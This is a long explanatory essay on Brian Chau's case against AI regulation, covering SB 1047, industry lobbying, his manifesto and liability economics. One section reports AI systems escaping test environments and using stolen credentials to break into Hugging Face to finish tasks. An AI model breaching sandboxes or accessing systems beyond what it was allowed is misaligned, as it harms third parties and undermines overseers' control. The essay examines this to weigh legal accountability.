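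Chau also said that California was fast-tracking the bill. Wiener denied it, and the record supports him. Wiener had published an outline in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* shows that it went through ordinary committee hearings and several rounds of amendments that spring, when the Assembly's vote was still months away. But another opponent, Democratic Representative Zoe Lofgren, wrote in August that the bill had moved faster than she expected.

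### The amendments, the veto and a narrower law

In August, Wiener removed the criminal penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that developers would face civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although before then a court could order them to fix an unreasonable risk.

In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau acknowledged that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways" but said its fines could still bankrupt any individual or small company. The April text capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. The maximum would be $10 million for a model that cost $100 million, but individuals and small companies don't usually train models that expensive.

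He also said that Wiener had only renamed the Frontier Model Division the Board of Frontier Models. That was inaccurate, because the two were separate bodies: an earlier California Assembly committee analysis describes a plan to put the Division under such a Board. But some of the Division's powers survived when it was abolished. Under the earlier plan, the Division could have updated the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. The bill that passed let another state agency adjust the compute threshold starting the same year, according to Inside Global Tech.

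Chau signed an open letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days. The law sets no specific safety standard. Smaller developers that reach the compute threshold have lighter duties, so the effect claim is much weaker against SB 53 than it was against the April version of SB 1047.

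The ideology claim is partly true, since people who fear extinction did help promote SB 1047, but they had allies with other aims. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, describes another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, as a progressive nonprofit that wanted the public computing cluster. According to Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, the legislature passed the bill with overwhelming majorities, and a legislator could vote for it to help prevent bioweapons and huge cyberattacks without having any opinion about extinction.

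### Which companies wanted regulation

Most of the industry fought SB 1047, although the bill was an opportunity for large AI companies to get protection if they were promoting fear to win it. Meta opposed it fiercely, according to Fortune. So did TechNet, a trade association, and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill but said it supported federal regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator also campaigned against it.

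Anthropic was the main exception among the leading labs. It asked for changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division, and then wrote a letter that many readers took as a tacit endorsement, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer, endorsed the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies also supported it, some against their employers' wishes.

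These positions count heavily against the idea that the industry as a whole was using warnings of extinction to get this law passed. They don't rule out a subtler motive, since a company could oppose a state law with real penalties and still welcome weak federal rules that it helped write.

OpenAI's later behavior fits the motive claim better. In 2025, OpenAI, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, while Anthropic supported it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. But in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add more rules to the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that the new rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors. Stricter rules may cost rivals more than they cost a company that already has to comply with the law. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each reason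 mattered.

The motive claim also applies poorly to people who don't run AI companies. Most of the early signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics. Time reported that in August 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig backed SB 1047 in a letter that called it "remarkably light-touch". Shutting startups out of the AI market would do little for most professors, though they can have grants, reputations and company ties to protect.

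By 2026 both sides had industry money. Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group had spent $28.4 million and received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted contributing.

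Meanwhile, groups that support AI safety rules were raising and spending millions. One of them, the Anthropic-backed Public First, had just given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener's run for Congress. Someone who suspects Anthropic of buying rules that suit it can cite that donation. But the same suspicion applies to the investors who paid to prevent rules, and they had started out in 2025 with far more money.

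## The case for faster progress and for punishing misuse only

Chau set out his own plan for AI policy in the manifesto he published to launch Alliance for the Future in 2024. He wants AI to develop quickly and openly, and the law to punish people who do harm with it rather than restrict the technology.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI prompted the idea for the Alliance. In a February 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, available as a rough transcript (*Transcript of EP 283*), Chau recalled that people in the industry feared the order would damage open source. They agreed that someone had to act, but they were all too busy. Chau volunteered, moved to Washington and co-founded the group.

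The chairman of Alliance for the Future is Perry Metzger, a computer scientist who runs an AI startup. The board also includes Guillaume Verdon of e/acc, who runs an AI hardware company, and Jon Askonas, a politics professor. The group's team page gives no date or reason for Chau's departure, but he was still speaking for the group in February 2025, so he probably left after that.

### The manifesto's argument

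Chau starts with stagnation, which he calls "the root cause of our greatest national problems". He means the fading American dream and a politics in which each side thinks it can gain only at the other's expense. He argues that AI would end this stagnation and take over work people hate, such as tax filing and call centers. He expects better jobs to follow, because earlier machines replaced deadly work like mining. He considers the last twenty years of automation an exception to that pattern.

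He gives no evidence that stagnation caused these problems, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim. If AI will make people richer and healthier, delaying it postpones those benefits, and anyone who proposes a delay should take that loss into account. How much delay is justified for safety still depends on how large the danger is, so the benefits of AI can't settle the dispute about extinction.

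He also argues that AI is "a process, not an object", meaning a set of statistical methods that range from programs one engineer could write in a night to models that cost billions. Nearly every company will use some of them, so an agency that licensed AI would have to inspect software, formulas and emails across the whole economy.

This is a good argument against licensing everything called AI. But SB 1047 was aimed at the largest models, and officials can tell a billion-dollar project from a program written in an evening. Chemistry is also used throughout the economy, and governments regulate explosives without licensing bakers. Chau made a similar point in 2025, when he complained that people talk about AI as if it were all one thing. Borrowing a comparison from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, he said that nobody asks a car dealer about the military's tests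 of the latest jet engine. By the same logic, rules for jet engines needn't burden people who drive cars.

Chau also warns that restrictions are hard to undo. His example is nuclear energy, which he says the United States has banned as a policy choice. It hasn't, and reactors supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. A weaker claim is reasonable, since slow and expensive approval is one reason the country has built so few new reactors. But President Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office, about fifteen months after it was issued. Releasing a model's weights is harder to reverse, so someone who worries about permanent mistakes should also worry about careless releases.

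Chau's military argument is that America won the Second World War and the Cold War by speeding up the development of technologies with both civilian and military uses. A phone's transmitter is much like a remotely detonated bomb's, and an army draws on the private sector's skills and factories. Chau concludes that restricting "dual-use" models will lead to American deaths.

The history is less one-sided than that, since the United States built the atomic bomb in secret and guarded the design. Chau now thinks the bomb is a bad comparison for AI. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the first country with a bomb could have ended the contest, whereas a country with slightly worse AI can still win by turning it into more useful products. If he is right, a short delay in building the most advanced models would do less military damage than the manifesto suggests.

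### Open models and AI pluralism

Chau's economic case for open models is that training a large model costs much more than adapting one. He puts the cost of hardware for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in the tens of millions of dollars. When a developer publishes such a model, other companies can adapt it without paying to train it again. Engineers without financial or institutional backing can work on it too, and outsiders can look for security flaws.

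He also calls AI the free speech issue of the decade. If a few companies supply the models that everyone writes with, those companies' politics will affect what everyone reads. His main example is Google's Gemini, whose image generator drew racially diverse Nazis. Chau blames Biden's executive order because Google's research paper mentions it. But the passage he quotes says that Google chose outside testers for their expertise in areas that included those named in the order, which doesn't show that the government caused the pictures. His broader point still holds, because users have a reason to want other models even if Google made this mistake on its own.

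Before the Alliance existed, Chau had made a wider case for variety under the name AI pluralism. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 200* is a rough record of how he explained it in September 2023. Chau thinks people who expect AI to do an old job in the old way are repeating the mistake of those who called the car a horseless carriage. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt worry that AI will make it easier to spread falsehoods. Chau answered that anyone could already spread a lie to millions, and that AI makes style easier to imitate. A crank can now write like the *New York Times*, so the newspaper loses an advantage that, in Chau's view, came from its prose more than its facts.

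Chau expects AI to improve political debate. Someone who wants more housing could use it to present the idea to libertarians as a free-market cause and to progressives as homes for the poor. Voters could describe their values to an AI and ask which candidates fit them. Rutt worried that a country with endless choices would lose its common culture, but Chau finds consensus stifling. He would rather people argue about thousands of issues than have the same few fights more angrily.

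Rutt also pointed out that he could now set up a fake newspaper good enough to fool the average American. Chau replied that if style is so persuasive, perhaps people believed the *Times* for its style rather than its accuracy. He may be right about the *Times*, but that doesn't help anyone who believes the fake. Polished writing used to take money and effort, so it was a rough sign that a publication was serious. Readers will need a better sign when anyone can produce it. Punishing misuse won't help much either, because a lot of misleading writing is legal.

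By 2025 Chau was putting more emphasis on economic power. He worried about a future in which AI drives the economy and about three people control it. He compared this to Saudi Arabia, where a few people control a resource that everyone depends on. He thought this future was less likely because of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of an existing one. Every improvement by the leader therefore helps its competitors catch up. By contrast, each new Facebook user makes it harder to start another Facebook.

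This is a strong reason to doubt that AI is a natural monopoly. But distillation can spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, and as more developers get powerful models, more people could misuse them or make a serious mistake. Pluralism therefore depends heavily on whether society can deal with misuse after it happens.

### Fraud by email

Chau's central principle is that the law should ban the harmful act and leave the tool alone. If someone uses C++, a common programming language, to write a program that hacks or defrauds people, the police go after that person, not every C++ programmer or the people who invented the language. Likewise, nobody punishes the inventor of email for an email scam. According to the manifesto, we have "always solved this problem the same way", but often we haven't. Cars are one of Chau's examples, and governments license drivers and require working brakes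 as well as punishing dangerous driving.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares two ways of controlling risk: liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and regulation, which makes them follow safety rules beforehand. Which works better depends on whether the authorities or the people involved know more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about civil lawsuits and Chau mostly writes about crime, but lawsuits and criminal punishment both rely on people fearing the consequences of what they do.

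Email fraud suits Chau's principle. Suppose a swindler takes $2,000 from a retiree with an email he knows is a lie. No regulator could know that in advance, but the loss is small enough to repay and the victim has a reason to complain. A court also has to deal only with fraudulent emails, while a licensing office would have to deal with everyone who sends email.

Many swindlers escape. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a later summary of the field, that courts can make up for this by raising damages. If only one culprit in ten has to pay, charging ten times the loss keeps the expected penalty equal to the harm. Here that would be $20,000, which a fair number of swindlers could pay. Even so, nobody relies on punishment alone to deal with email fraud. Email providers also filter out huge numbers of fraudulent messages before anyone reads them.

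### When the culprit can't pay

The principle runs into trouble when the harm is very large. In Shavell's model, a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm an accident would do. Society wants to minimize:

x + p(x) × h

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces exactly the same costs, so it takes the right amount of care. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If its assets, A, are worth less than h, it will minimize:

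x + p(x) × A

Suppose a company worth $1 billion could cause a $100 billion disaster, and a $50 million precaution would lower the probability by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society (1 percent of $100 billion) but only $10 million to the company, which can lose no more than the $1 billion it has. A company that cares only about money will therefore skip it. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave no court, no victim to compensate and no culprit to punish.

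Prison can deter some people who couldn't pay damages, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies, along with safety regulation and minimum asset requirements. But the threat of prison won't deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, and it does little to prevent an accident that nobody foresees.

Governments could also make AI companies buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that even large firms can be unable to pay the damages they owe, and that premiums based on risk would make them pay for expected losses in advance. The government has to require this insurance because a company has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay. Insurers would also need to judge how careful each company is, and they couldn't cover losses larger than their own resources. Compulsory insurance is less restrictive than licensing, but it still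 restricts companies before anyone has done harm.

Rutt raised a version of this problem when he asked Chau about homemade plagues. Chau recalled a story in which members of Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether Meta's model might give out a recipe for a toxin, and Zuckerberg found the recipe on Google. If such information is so dangerous, Chau asked, why isn't it a danger already? He also thinks that since the September 11 attacks, Americans have become too ready to suspect their neighbors of being terrorists.

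The Google argument holds for a model that only repeats what a search would find, but it is weaker for one that can explain why an experiment failed and what to try next. Models have improved a great deal since Chau made the argument. It is also only an argument that the disaster is unlikely, so it doesn't show that punishment would be enough if he were wrong.

Chau's best defense is that regulators know less about AI than the companies do. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulation falls short because regulators don't know enough, and liability falls short because some culprits can't pay or are never sued. Either can work better than the other, but using both is generally best. This supports Chau on ordinary crimes, where punishment works fairly well, but not on catastrophes.

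### Break-ins that nobody ordered

A different problem appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that an AI system had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The system was looking for information it needed to complete a task, as Tucker recounts in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. In the four cases that Anthropic assessed, its models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic judged the models reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems they accessed were real, though they didn't try to hide what they had done.

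The comparison with C++ fails in these cases because a C++ program can have bugs, but it doesn't decide to break into another company to help with its assignment. Nobody had asked for a break-in, so there was no misuser to punish. FBI Director Kash Patel took a position close to Chau's when he told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes, not people who lawfully create something that a criminal then changes. Under that policy, the companies would probably face no charges.

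The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is also a poor fit. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors have to prove a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to that law as it stands. The law professor Paul Ohm illustrated the gap at a Senate hearing, saying that reports of the Hugging Face incident would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

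The gap may narrow with each incident. The attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company could claim it didn't know its models might do this. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks existing statutes could reach a company that tests its agents recklessly. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should itself be a crime. That would punish carelessness, a substantial change from punishing only misuse.

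Civil lawsuits look more promising because the burden of proof is lower. Law professor Matthew Tokson outlined two approaches in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the damage no matter how careful it was.

Shavell's work helps to choose between negligence and strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how much care a company should have taken, which is difficult when AI testing is so new. Under strict liability, it only has to establish that the company caused the harm, and how much. Negligence also does little to limit how often companies do something dangerous. A lab that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to run fewer risky tests.

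American law mostly reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. But according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that existing doctrines, including the one for "abnormally dangerous activities", could make AI developers account for the risks they impose on others. Courts may not need to understand how a model works internally. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

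Someone still has to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in the summer that the company wouldn't take legal action at that time, although he wanted lawmakers to address the problem. Shavell expected that some victims wouldn't sue, because they weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the money they might win, not against the accidents it might prevent elsewhere. Public officials can partly make up for this. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and some experts think the Federal Trade Commission could treat such break-ins as an unfair business practice.

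The large AI companies can probably pay for the damage from these break-ins, so holding them liable could work well. It would work much less well if an equally reckless agent disabled a power grid.

### "Neither inevitable nor infinite"

Brian Chau forecast that AI progress would slow and also feared that regulators would stop it. He wrote in a 2023 essay that "AI progress is neither inevitable nor infinite." Methods eventually stop yielding gains, and progress continues only if people keep funding it and working on it. The two claims fit together because if each improvement costs more than the last, an extra regulatory burden is more likely to make the next one not worth pursuing.

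The essay is harder to reconcile with the manifesto. In 2023 Chau told economists to assume that AI would stay close to its current abilities, and a year later he promised that it would reverse decades of stagnation. He could hold both views because he believed that existing models would cause an economic revolution if enough people used them. This belief also explains why the essay warns more against restricting access to AI than against restricting its development. But if most of the benefit comes from using models that already exist, rules that apply only to training much larger ones should do less harm than the manifesto implies.

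The claim that progress isn't inevitable also separates Chau from a common form of accelerationism. *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, Sexton's memo for the think tank Third Way, describes e/acc as a counterpart to effective altruism that treats AI as the best means of improving human life. Its followers see accelerating technology as both a goal and something that happens naturally. Chau thinks politics can stop it, and his manifesto quotes the investor Peter Thiel's warning against believing that technology has a will of its own. If bad regulation could stop progress by accident, governments could also stop it deliberately, which offers some comfort to people who want to pause AI.

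Chau differed with Verdon on philosophy, but he differs from the investor Marc Andreessen partly in tone. Andreessen has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that delaying life-saving AI through regulation is a form of murder. Chau quotes Andreessen with approval in the manifesto, and his own warning about American lives is close to this. But in 2023 Chau wrote that both overcorrection and undercorrection have real consequences, which leaves room for some regulation. He doesn't strictly favor free markets on trade either. In February 2025 he supported trade and industrial policy against China, though he thought the United States could probably do without tariffs on Canada.
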